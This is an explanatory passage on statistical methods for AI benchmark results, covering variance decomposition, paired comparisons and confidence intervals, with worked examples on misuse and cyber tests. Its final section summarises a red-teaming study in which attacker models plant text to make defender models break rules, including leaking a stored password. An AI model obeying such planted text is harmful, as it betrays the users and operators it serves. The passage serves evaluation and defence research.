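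The square root of a variance component is a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, in percentage points. It is about 24 points for attempts, 30 for the interaction, 18 for tasks within a stratum and 2.6 for models. The six leaderboard scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the estimated true spread between the models is a little over half the observed spread.

Statistical software usually estimates variance components by another method, restricted maximum likelihood. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which splits up disagreement between language models that rate the same texts, notes that the two methods agree when every model rates every text. The arithmetic above is therefore enough for a leaderboard on which every model attempts every task equally often. That arithmetic can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. This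 would have happened here if the mean square for models had been below 0.50. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero, as in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026).

### What the shares mean for a ranking

Strata account for 27% of the variation and models for less than 1%. It is tempting to conclude that difficulty drowns out the differences between models, but this is wrong when all models face the same tasks. Each result is a sum:

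result = average + stratum + task + model + interaction + chance.

Subtracting model B's result on a task from model A's result on the same task removes the average and the effects of the stratum and the task. This leaves the difference between the models, their interactions with that task, and chance. Task difficulty would matter to the ranking only if each model had received its own random selection of tasks, since a model could then lead by drawing easy ones.

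The models can still differ in ways that matter in practice when the share is only 0.7%, since that figure includes the 12-point gap between A and F. The share is small because it compares squared distances and because a single attempt is so unpredictable. For example, if two models succeed 56% and 44% of the time, each lies 6 points from their average, so the variance between them is 0.06², or 0.0036. The total variance of single results, which average 50%, is 0.25. The model's identity therefore explains only 1.4% of the variation in single results, but a security team would have good reason to care which model it used.

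The models' share of the variance also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Models of similar size tend to have similar scores, so comparing only such models keeps the share low. Adding a seventh, much weaker model that succeeds in only 18 of 350 attempts raises the share from 0.7% to 8.6%, although models A to F are unchanged. A large share can therefore reflect wide differences in capability among the chosen models rather than a good test.

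The interaction between model and task, at 33% of the variance, makes a ranking uncertain. With a standard deviation of 30 points, model A could lead model B by two points on average but easily be 40 points ahead on one task and 40 behind on the next. These differences partly cancel over 70 tasks, but the remainder can exceed two points. More attempts at the same tasks would not remove it, because those tasks would still favor the same models.

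Some of the interaction may be systematic. In the earlier weighting example, model A did better on easy tasks and model B on hard ones. Of the interaction's 345 degrees of freedom, 15 concern such differences between strata. An evaluator who fixed the strata and their weights in advance can separate this part and need not attribute it to chance in the choice of tasks.

### Testing whether the six models differ at all

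If the six models had the same generalized accuracy, the mean square for models would be about the same as the one for the interaction. An *F test* compares the two:

*F* = 0.73 / 0.50 = 1.46.

If the models were equally good, a ratio with 5 and 345 degrees of freedom would exceed about 2.2 in 5% of tests and would be 1.46 or more in about 20%. So the leaderboard doesn't establish that any of its models is better than any other on tasks of this kind, or that they are equal.

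Benchmark accuracy, by contrast, concerns only these 70 tasks. A model being especially good at some of them is therefore part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and only variation between repeated attempts counts as luck. The ratio is then 0.73 / 0.06 = 12.2, far above the threshold, so the models almost certainly differ on this test, as Anna and Ben did on their exam paper.

The true spread is very uncertain because six models are a small sample. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on the size of benchmarks that language models grade, makes the same point about its own data. The error components there have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the variance between systems has only one fewer than the number of systems. For A to F, that is five. The standard 95% interval divides the sum of squares for models by 12.83 and by 0.83, the values between which a chi-squared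 variable with five degrees of freedom falls 95% of the time. This puts the true mean square for models between 0.28 and 4.4. Subtracting 0.50 and dividing by 350 gives a variance between less than zero and 0.011, and hence a spread between zero and about 10 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from six identical models to a population of models that differ by more than twice as much as the scores suggest.

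One can object to treating the models as a sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose them on purpose and don't want to draw conclusions about models in general. That seems right for a team that has to pick one of these six. The F test is the same either way. The team can ignore the interval for the wider population of models, but an institute that wants to know how much open-weight models of this size differ needs it.

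### Generalizability theory

Psychologists face the same problem when several examiners mark the same pupils' essays. They developed *generalizability theory* for such cases. It estimates a variance component for each source of error, and then how reliable an average over many examiners and questions would be. The analyst first has to specify what the test is meant to tell apart, such as the pupils in a school or the models on a leaderboard. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats the models as the thing measured, and notes that earlier applications to language models had used the test question instead.

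The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the final scores that reflects true differences. Averaging over 70 tasks divides the interaction by 70, and averaging over 350 attempts divides the chance component by 350:

error = 0.088 / 70 + 0.06 / 350 = 0.00143

coefficient = 0.00066 / (0.00066 + 0.00143) = 0.32.

About a third of the variance in the six scores comes from true differences between the models. This formula omits task difficulty because it cancels out when models are compared with each other. It doesn't cancel out when an evaluator compares one model with a fixed danger level, because selecting easy tasks by chance would raise the model's score but not the danger level. A stricter coefficient for that comparison also includes the variance between tasks, 0.0336 / 70, as error, and is 0.26 for the six models.

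Separating the interaction between model and task from chance requires repeated attempts, because a single attempt per task merges the two into one number. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor" and used three runs for that reason.

### The same split on the log-odds scale

Adding up effects in percentage points has a flaw. If a task is 10 points harder than average, a model that usually succeeds 5% of the time would have a success rate of −5% on it. Statisticians avoid this by working with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 20% has −1.39 and 5% has −2.94, and no sum of log-odds can produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. The *mixed logistic model* makes the split on this scale:

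log-odds of success = average + model + stratum + task + interaction.

The statistical model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. The evaluator chose the four strata, so the model estimates a separate fixed value for each. It treats tasks and interactions as random draws from bell curves and estimates the widths of those curves. It has no separate term for repeated attempts because the success rate *p* already determines the variance of a single attempt, *p*(1 − *p*).

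Leave out the strata and the interaction, and what remains is the *Rasch model*, the simplest model in item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *z*, and the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)).

Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance of success on every task. Benchmark results are commonly reported only as a total score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if this total contains everything the results reveal about ability, the data must follow the Rasch model. Results on any two tasks should then be positively correlated across models, so a negative correlation can help to expose a faulty question. Anyone who ranks models by their totals and expects the same order on every task is therefore assuming that the largest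 item in the variance table above is zero.

The shares of variance depend on whether success is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose one model is better than another by one unit of log-odds on every task. If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, the stronger one solves it 73% of the time, a gap of 23 points. If the weaker model solves it 5% of the time, the stronger one solves it 12.5% of the time, a gap of only 7.5 points. This looks like an interaction between model and task in percentage points, but there is none in log-odds. The hardest tasks also have more influence in log-odds. The success rate falls by 15 points between strata 3 and 4 of the leaderboard and by 30 points between strata 1 and 2, but the 15-point drop is larger in log-odds.

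The variance due to chance has no natural size on the log-odds scale. Some analysts set it to 3.29 by convention and others leave it out, so variance shares from two papers may not be comparable even if both use log-odds. Messing calculated the shares in both percentage points and log-odds for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions had the largest share on both scales, but the share for prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. For a leaderboard that reports success rates, percentage points seem adequate for the large components. With strata at 80% and 5%, the small components are worth checking in log-odds.

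### Mixed models in use at NIST and AISI

Keller and colleagues fitted logistic mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tests) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages, but had narrower confidence intervals. The method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, though there are some ways to check them.

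Splitting the variance also showed differences between tasks with similar average scores. The models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", where a model decides whether an argument is valid. NIST reports that results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question. Retrying would therefore help more with the fallacies.

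On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. When evaluators form strata from human judgements and the labels are poor, variation that should appear between strata appears between tasks within strata instead.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a framework built at AISI for tests with nested data, where repeated attempts are grouped within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains. It uses *partial pooling*, which means the estimate for each group also uses data from the other groups. For instance, a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for a second, especially if the second has little data. The framework is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per group.

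In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. This is as much a choice to weight the domains equally as a statistical improvement, and an evaluator could reach the same midpoint by averaging the two domain scores. But the hierarchical model also widens the interval to reflect how much the domains differ.

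The method is Bayesian, so the analyst has to supply a *prior*, which states what values are plausible before seeing the data. When Luettgau and colleagues compared two models, their prior for the spread between models put 95% of the probability below 0.2 units of log-odds, or about 5 points for models near 50%. They had between 257 and 3,498 questions per subject, enough for the data to largely outweigh this prior in the estimates for each subject. But for the spread between six models, the data are consistent with anything from zero to 10 points, so such a prior would largely determine the estimate. Anyone who uses the method on a small leaderboard should try several priors and publish how the results change. They would also need to add terms for single tasks and for the interaction of models with tasks, because the published equations only go down to the level of subjects.

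### What splits of real leaderboards look like

Published variance decompositions mostly cover general reasoning and software work rather than misuse, but they are still the best check on whether the split assumed for A to F is realistic.

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 models 30 times each on six benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and sonnet writing. They attributed variance to factors in a fixed order: benchmarks and models, the interaction between those two, individual questions, the interaction between models and questions, repeated runs, and finally the number of tokens used. Together, these factors accounted for 73.3% of the variance. The largest contributors were the difficulty of questions and the interactions of models with benchmarks and with questions. Repeated runs accounted for only 0.6%.

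The 0.6% appears to measure whether a whole run went better or worse than the other 29, so it isn't proof that repetition hardly matters. If a model solves one question by luck and misses another in the same run, the run's average barely changes, and the variation goes into the unexplained remainder of 26.7%. That remainder is therefore the better match for the 19.4% that repeated attempts contribute on the invented leaderboard. Chance has a large effect on single questions, but most of it averages out over a whole run.

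*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The benchmark accounted for 43.1% of the variance, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The model's architecture accounted for 4.2%, the contributor who submitted it for 8.6%, and its type of post-training or deployment for 1.9%. With the interactions among them, these three features accounted for about 27%, nearly 40 times the model's share on the invented leaderboard.

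Two differences explain most of that contrast. First, each data point in this analysis is a model's average over a whole benchmark, and averaging had already reduced chance variation and most of the interaction between models and individual questions before the variance was divided up. Second, the models varied widely, and size alone was linked to roughly 40% of the variance. Ranking only similar models is meant to remove that variance.

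Contributors explained more of the variance than architecture did. Hardy and colleagues interpret this as the effect of training data, computing power and tuning methods that the leaderboard doesn't record, and they warn against reading it as a personal effect. They also note that many entries are variants of a few base models, so 4,000 entries carry less information than 4,000 independent models would. The same problem affects small comparisons. An evaluator who includes both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, has fewer than two independent examples of what open-weight developers can do. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the entries by an estimate of general ability that adjusts for such features, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

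The comparison closest in form to the invented leaderboard is *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) made for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Seven models attempted 100 programming tasks five times each, with partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports two kinds of 95% interval for each score. The first reflects how much the score would change with a different selection of tasks, and ranges from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. The second reflects only reruns on the same tasks, and ranges from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points. The intervals for task selection were two to ten times wider, so a leaderboard that reports only the variation between reruns greatly overstates its precision.

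The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, illustrate the interaction between model and task. Their averages were 3.6 points apart, but their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. The published intervals and the correlation imply that the gap between them on a single task had a standard deviation of about 28 points. The same calculation gives about 45 for two models on the invented leaderboard. Some of this difference is expected because partial credit produces fewer extreme results than pass/fail scoring, but the assumed interaction may also be somewhat too large.

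In Messing's analysis of MMLU, questions within the same subject contributed 72.2% of the variance of the average score, the interaction of questions with models 10.5% and the models themselves 6.7%, with the rest mostly between subjects. These are shares of the variance of an average over many questions, which removes almost all the chance variation, so they can't be compared directly with the 33% and 0.7% for A to F. The ratio between questions and interaction is still informative. Questions contributed about seven times as much as the interaction on MMLU, whereas on the invented leaderboard the interaction is larger than the variance between tasks in a stratum. Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects may be easy or hard for most models alike.

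### Cyber and biology tasks

Published counts allow a partial split of the variance for a misuse-relevant skill, finding software vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, five of them open-weight, the source code of real software with 95 known vulnerabilities. The researchers work for AISLE, a security company whose own system had found all 95. A model got credit for a vulnerability if it reported the right flaw in at least one of four passes over the code. When the models first prepared a briefing on the code, they each found between 38 and 65 of the vulnerabilities.

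Models account for 7.6 of the total sum of squares of 235.9 in the ten counts, or 3.2%. The programming language of the software accounts for roughly 19%, judging by the median model, which found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. So here too, strata account for more of the variance than models do, about six times as much.

The counts also limit how large the interaction can be. All ten models found 21 of the vulnerabilities and no model found another 11, so at least a third of the variation lies between vulnerabilities, including differences between languages. The interaction and chance together account for between a fifth and just under two thirds. The counts can't separate the two because they merge four passes into one outcome. Even if the two accounted for the largest possible share, the F ratio for the models would be about 4.8, above the threshold of about 1.9,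 so these ten models do differ in how many vulnerabilities of this kind they find. Differences between the models explain only 3% of the variation, but their range of 28 points is more than twice the range from A to F.

Results varied more from pass to pass than they do in the invented leaderboard. Of the model-vulnerability pairs where the model found the vulnerability at least once, 62% were found in only some of the four passes. These inconsistent pairs make up about a third of all pairs, compared with 20 to 30% for A to F.

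*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* covers 50 models and 50 vulnerabilities, with ten runs each. It fitted three abilities per model because one was not enough for its purposes. Even then, the number of successes in ten runs varied more than it would for independent runs at the predicted success rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same excess variation on a mathematics competition and a test of tool use, and accounted for it by adding one parameter to a Rasch model.

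The excess has two possible explanations. The ten runs may have influenced one another, for instance because they shared a server that was having problems. Or the model's success rate on that vulnerability may differ from what its general ability predicts, which is a model-by-task interaction. We can't distinguish the two with only one batch of runs per pair. The second explanation seems more natural for independent runs, and if it is right, these results are evidence that interactions on cyber tasks are substantial. It is harder to judge how much of the results is due to chance, because *Silent Failures* deliberately selected vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others.

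*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten models on 23 cybersecurity tests and finds that one underlying dimension explains 95.25% of the variance in scores, so a model that is good at one test is nearly always good at the others. These scores are averages over whole tests, in which differences on single questions have largely cancelled out. Models can therefore keep almost the same order from test to test and still differ in which flaws they find. The result suggests that when models differ greatly in strength, the interaction between model and task won't overturn their broad order, but it gives little reason to expect a stable order among six models within 12 points of one another.

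Chance can also account for most of the variance. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a simulated network that AI agents defend against an intruder. The defender is a small trained program rather than a language model. Across 100 scenarios, randomness in the defender's own choices accounted for 88.9% of the variance in outcomes, and scenario difficulty accounted for the rest. The 95% interval for the 88.9% figure ran from 71.6% to 99.8%, so even 100 scenarios give only a rough estimate of a variance component. An evaluator can't apply the split from one kind of cyber task to another, and a small pilot with repeated attempts is the safer way to find out which source of variance matters.

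The nearest equivalent for biology is NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, which includes biology, physics and chemistry questions. Chemistry was clearly the hardest of the three for the 22 models. But these are academic science questions, so the results are little evidence of how models would differ on troubleshooting a virology experiment, where one model's training data may cover a technique that another's lacks.

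## Error bars for one model and for the gap between two

The 95% margin on model A's success rate of 50% can be 2.6 points or 10.5 points, calculated from the same 350 attempts. An error bar describes how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test, so the margin depends on whether the evaluator would run the same 70 tasks again or collect 70 new ones.

### Four margins for one score

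The variance components from the previous section are enough to calculate each margin. Every margin is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is the square root of the value in the middle column.

| What would change in a repeat | Variance of the score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at these 70 tasks | 0.06 / 350 | ±2.6 points |
| 350 attempts, wrongly treated as independent | 0.25 / 350 | ±5.2 points |
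| Attempts, and tasks within the same strata | 0.1216 / 70 + 0.06 / 350 | ±8.6 points |
| Attempts, and tasks from any stratum | 0.1892 / 70 + 0.06 / 350 | ±10.5 points |

The first margin belongs to benchmark accuracy, where only luck in the attempts can move the score. For a task that A solved *c* times out of five, the estimated variance of one attempt is

(*c*/5) × (1 − *c*/5) × 5/4,

where the factor 5/4 corrects for measuring the spread around an average taken from the same five attempts. This gives 0 for a task with five equal results, 0.2 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.3 for a split of two to three. With 12 tasks of the second kind and six of the third, the average over 70 tasks is (12 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3) / 70 = 0.06. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on narrow intervals under fixed budgets, also builds its intervals from disagreements between repeated runs.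 On a programming test, its method gave narrower intervals for all 16 model configurations than a version that left out the number of disagreements.

The second margin comes from the coin-toss formula, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 350). It is twice as wide as it should be for a rerun of the same tasks, because the formula treats differences in difficulty as luck. It is also too narrow for new tasks, because the formula treats five attempts at one task as attempts at five different tasks.

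The third margin is for generalized accuracy, provided the new test has the same number of tasks in each stratum. A's success rate now also depends on how hard the new tasks are within their strata (0.0336) and how well they happen to suit A (0.088), which add up to 0.1216. An evaluator who has only A's results can get the same margin directly. Take A's success rate on each task, compute the variance *s*² of these rates within each stratum, and combine them as

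√( Σ *W*² *s*² / *n* ),

where *W* is the stratum's weight and *n* its number of tasks.

The fourth margin adds the variance between strata, 142.0 / 2,100 = 0.0676. It is right if the evaluator picked 70 tasks without regard to difficulty, since another 70 might include more hard ones. The evaluator of models A to F fixed the number of tasks per stratum, so the 8.6-point margin is the better choice. Neither margin accounts for an attacker whose targets are harder or easier overall than the test tasks.

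Real results show the same pattern. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The interval from the coin-toss formula was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05, and too wide for repeat runs on the same problems by a factor of 1.96. Both factors are about 2.0 for model A.

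An evaluator can predict the first factor from the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variance in single results that lies between tasks. With *R* attempts per task, the coin-toss interval is too narrow by

√( 1 + (*R* − 1) ρ ).

For model A, ρ is 0.1892 / 0.2492 = 0.76, so the factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.76) = 2.0. The median ρ in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74. They ran the models with little randomness in word choice, which makes repeated runs more alike, so ρ may be lower at settings with more randomness.

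### Where the methods come from

The usual reference for these methods in AI evaluation is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score, adjusting that error when questions come in related groups, sampling several answers per question to reduce chance variation, comparing models question by question, and working out beforehand how small a gap the test can detect.

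Related groups, or *clusters*, are common in reading tests, which often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten about separate passages. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ (sum of deviations in the cluster)² ),

where a deviation is the score on one question minus the average score, and the outer sum runs over clusters. If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up before squaring and the error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, it made a difference of only 10%.

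The five attempts at one task are a cluster, which is why the coin-toss formula fails for model A. Tasks can also form larger clusters, as when several target flaws in the same program. Suppose the 70 tasks came from 14 programs, five from each, and A's success rates on tasks from the same program had a correlation of 0.3 within strata. The margin of 8.6 points would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), to 12.7. An evaluator should therefore record where each task came from and cluster on the largest unit, here the program.

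Miller advises against reducing chance variation by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Suppose a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives a variance between questions of 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the chance variation, but the variance between questions, which repeated attempts cannot reduce, triples to 1/4. The model may also behave differently from the one people use.

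For questions that a model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score. This removes chance variation. Open-weight models suit this method because anyone who runs one can see these probabilities. The method could work for multiple-choice virology questions, but not for an agent that takes 30 steps to break into a server.

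### The gap between two models

To compare A with F, subtract F's success rate from A's on each task and average the 70 differences. The standard error of this paired difference is √(*s*² / 70), where *s*² is the variance of the differences. Task difficulty drops out, so only the interactions and the luck of the two models remain:

√( 2 × (0.088 / 70 + 0.06 / 350) ) = 5.3 points,

which gives a margin of 10.5 points for new tasks. For the same 70 tasks, only luck remains:

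√( 2 × 0.06 / 350 ) = 1.9 points,

and the margin is 3.6.

A leads F by 12.3 points, and the interval for that gap on new tasks runs from 1.8 to 22.8. It is the only one of the fifteen gaps that exceeds its margin on new tasks, and that is before any correction for fifteen comparisons. B's 10.3-point lead over F falls just short. On the same 70 tasks, the margin is 3.6 points, and every gap exceeds it except the five between neighbours in the ranking. A's 2-point lead over B is within both margins.

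How much pairing helps depends on the correlation *r* between the two models' success rates across tasks:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_F² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_F.

A model's score has a standard error of 5.4 points if the strata are ignored. If the two models' scores were treated as independent, the margin for the gap would be 14.9 points, and the interval for A's lead over F would include zero. But both models attempt the same tasks, so their scores can be paired task by task. The variance components imply a correlation of 0.50 between the paired scores, which reduces the margin to 10.5 points without any extra testing. That correlation is realistic, since Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports values between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. Pairing doesn't reduce the noise between reruns of the same tasks, because the random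 variation in A's results on a task is unrelated to the variation in F's.

A reader who sees only two scores and their error bars can't make this adjustment. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task, or at least the paired differences and their standard errors, as Miller recommends.

Two models' error bars can overlap even when the gap between their scores exceeds its margin of error, so the overlap check many readers use is too strict. On the same 70 tasks, A's interval runs from 47.4% to 52.6% and C's from 43.4% to 48.6%. These intervals overlap, but the gap of 4.0 points is larger than its margin of 3.6. Before rounding, each bar extends 2.57 points to either side, so the bars separate only when the gap passes 5.1 points. That threshold allows for both scores being off by the full margin in opposite directions. Independent errors rarely do this, so the gap's margin is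 √(2.57² + 2.57²) = 3.6.

Error bars that are too narrow for the question cause the opposite mistake, because they can make an uncertain gap look established. If the bars reflect only variation between reruns, those of A and E are far apart, but A's 9.1-point lead over E has a margin of error of 10.5 points when generalized to new tasks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns that reading overlapping bars by eye doesn't show whether the top scorer is best. The evaluator should plot the gap with its own interval.

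### When the bell curve is a poor fit

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, even if single results do not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should not rely on it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

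They tested this on simulated results, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions.

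Much of the trouble with error bars comes from success rates near 0 or 100%. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, the usual interval had zero width for models that got everything right or everything wrong, and for others it extended past 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the evaluator's data, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

For a single model with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, both of which had close to their stated coverage. For clustered questions in small datasets, even intervals based on the clustered standard error that Miller recommends had less than their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters stayed close to it. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

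This is a fair objection to applying Miller's formulas to small tests, although the simulations favored the Bayesian methods by drawing the true rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assumed as a prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for independent questions were sometimes too wide, but still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. In paired comparisons, the usual interval did worse than the Bayesian one when the two models were far apart in ability, but about as well when they were equally good, which is reassuring for a leaderboard of similar models.

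For model A's overall score, the choice between counting tasks and counting attempts as the sample matters more than the choice of formula. A 95% interval that actually covers the true value 92.5% of the time is about 9% too narrow, equivalent to using 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Treating A's 350 attempts as independent gives an interval that would cover its generalized accuracy only about 77% of the time, even with the strata held fixed. With 70 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the normal approximation is probably good enough, though Bowyer and colleagues deny that there is a fixed number of questions above which it is safe.

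Arawjo ran further simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items. The results support the Wilson interval for single success rates. For paired pass-or-fail results, a method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. Bootstrap intervals for paired results never reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

The Bonett–Price method needs only three counts: the number of tasks *n*, the number *b* that only the first model solved, and the number *c* that only the second solved. It adds one task to both *b* and *c*:

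gap = (*b* − *c*) / (*n* + 2)

SE = √( ( (*b* + *c* + 2) / (*n* + 2) − gap² ) / (*n* + 2) ).

Suppose A and B each made one attempt at the 70 tasks, and 11 were solved only by A and 10 only by B. The gap is 1.4 points, with a margin of 13.1. Neither figure depends on how many of the other 49 tasks both models solved. The formula treats each task as either solved or failed, so it doesn't fit the leaderboard, where five attempts per task can also give success rates such as 20% or 60%. Arawjo's software has a version for repeated runs, but he left its validation to future work. For A to F, the usual paired interval seems a reasonable choice.

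### Two successes in forty attempts

The choice of formula matters more in the hardest stratum, where each model made 40 attempts at eight tasks and succeeded twice on average. For a model with exactly two successes, a rate of 5%, four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Usual (bell curve) | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.6% to 16.9% |
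| Bayesian, with an even prior | 1.5% to 16.5% |

The usual interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is almost 5 points below those of the other intervals. It uses the standard error for the observed rate of 5%, but results from a model with a true rate of 15% would vary much more.

The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate *p*. It contains every *p* that satisfies

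|0.05 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / 40 ).

The exact interval uses the probabilities of the counts directly. Its lower end is the success rate at which two or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the other two.

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. Two successes and 38 failures turn this into a Beta(3, 39) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the starting assumption.

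All four methods still treat the 40 attempts as independent. If the intraclass correlation in this stratum is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the 40 attempts are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Using 13.3 attempts in the Wilson formula gives an interval of roughly 0.7% to 29%. This adjustment is crude because the correlation is assumed, but it could change a decision. If the danger level were a 20% success rate on such tasks, the model would be safely below it under the first Wilson interval but not under the adjusted one.

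### What zero successes can show

If a model fails every attempt, the usual interval has zero width at 0%. The *rule of three* is better: after zero successes in *n* independent attempts, the upper 95% limit for the success rate is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data*, a paper on how to interpret missing reports, credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This rule follows from the chance of *n* failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. Zero successes in 40 attempts therefore give a limit of about 7.5%. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

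Medical researchers use the rule for rare side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Forty attempts at eight tasks are not independent in the way that 40 patients are. If a model always gets the same result when it retries a task, 40 failed attempts count as only eight independent failures. The rule of three is meant for samples above 30, so the upper limit on the success rate *p* has to be found by solving (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, which gives 31%. The true limit for new tasks of this kind is between about 7% and 31%, depending on how much results vary between attempts at the same task.

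*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The same advice applies to misuse tests. Zero successes under a tight token limit give an upper bound on the model's success rate under that limit, but an attacker may use more tokens. If some of the failures were refusals, the bound applies only to the model as released.

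### A comparison across 21 scenarios

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a test of how well models resist manipulation, reports counts detailed enough to try these methods on. In each scenario, the defending model does a job such as reviewing expenses. An attacking model controls part of the text the defender reads and has up to 15 rounds to make it break a rule. Three closed models served as both attackers and defenders. Each combination of attacker, defender and scenario had five battles, so each defender fought 315 battles over 21 scenarios.

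Attacks succeeded in 25 battles against Claude Opus 4.6 (7.9%) and in 30 against GPT-5.4 (9.5%). Jain and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of 55 successes as given and computes how often chance would split them at least this unevenly between two equally resistant models. This probability, the *p-value*, was 0.57. They then used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which removes variation in difficulty between scenarios by comparing the models within each combination of scenario and attacker and adding up the differences. The p-value fell to 0.45. Neither result is evidence that one model is more resistant overall.

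The two models differ much more clearly in individual scenarios than in their totals. Their counts differ in 10 of the 21 scenarios (the paper's figure of 14 also includes the third defender, Gemini 2.5 Pro). In a scenario about keeping a previous user's password secret, attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 battles against Opus and 1 of 15 against GPT-5.4. In one about drafting replies to support tickets, attacks succeeded 8 times against Opus and 13 times against GPT-5.4. The stratified test adds these differences with their signs, so those in opposite directions offset each other.

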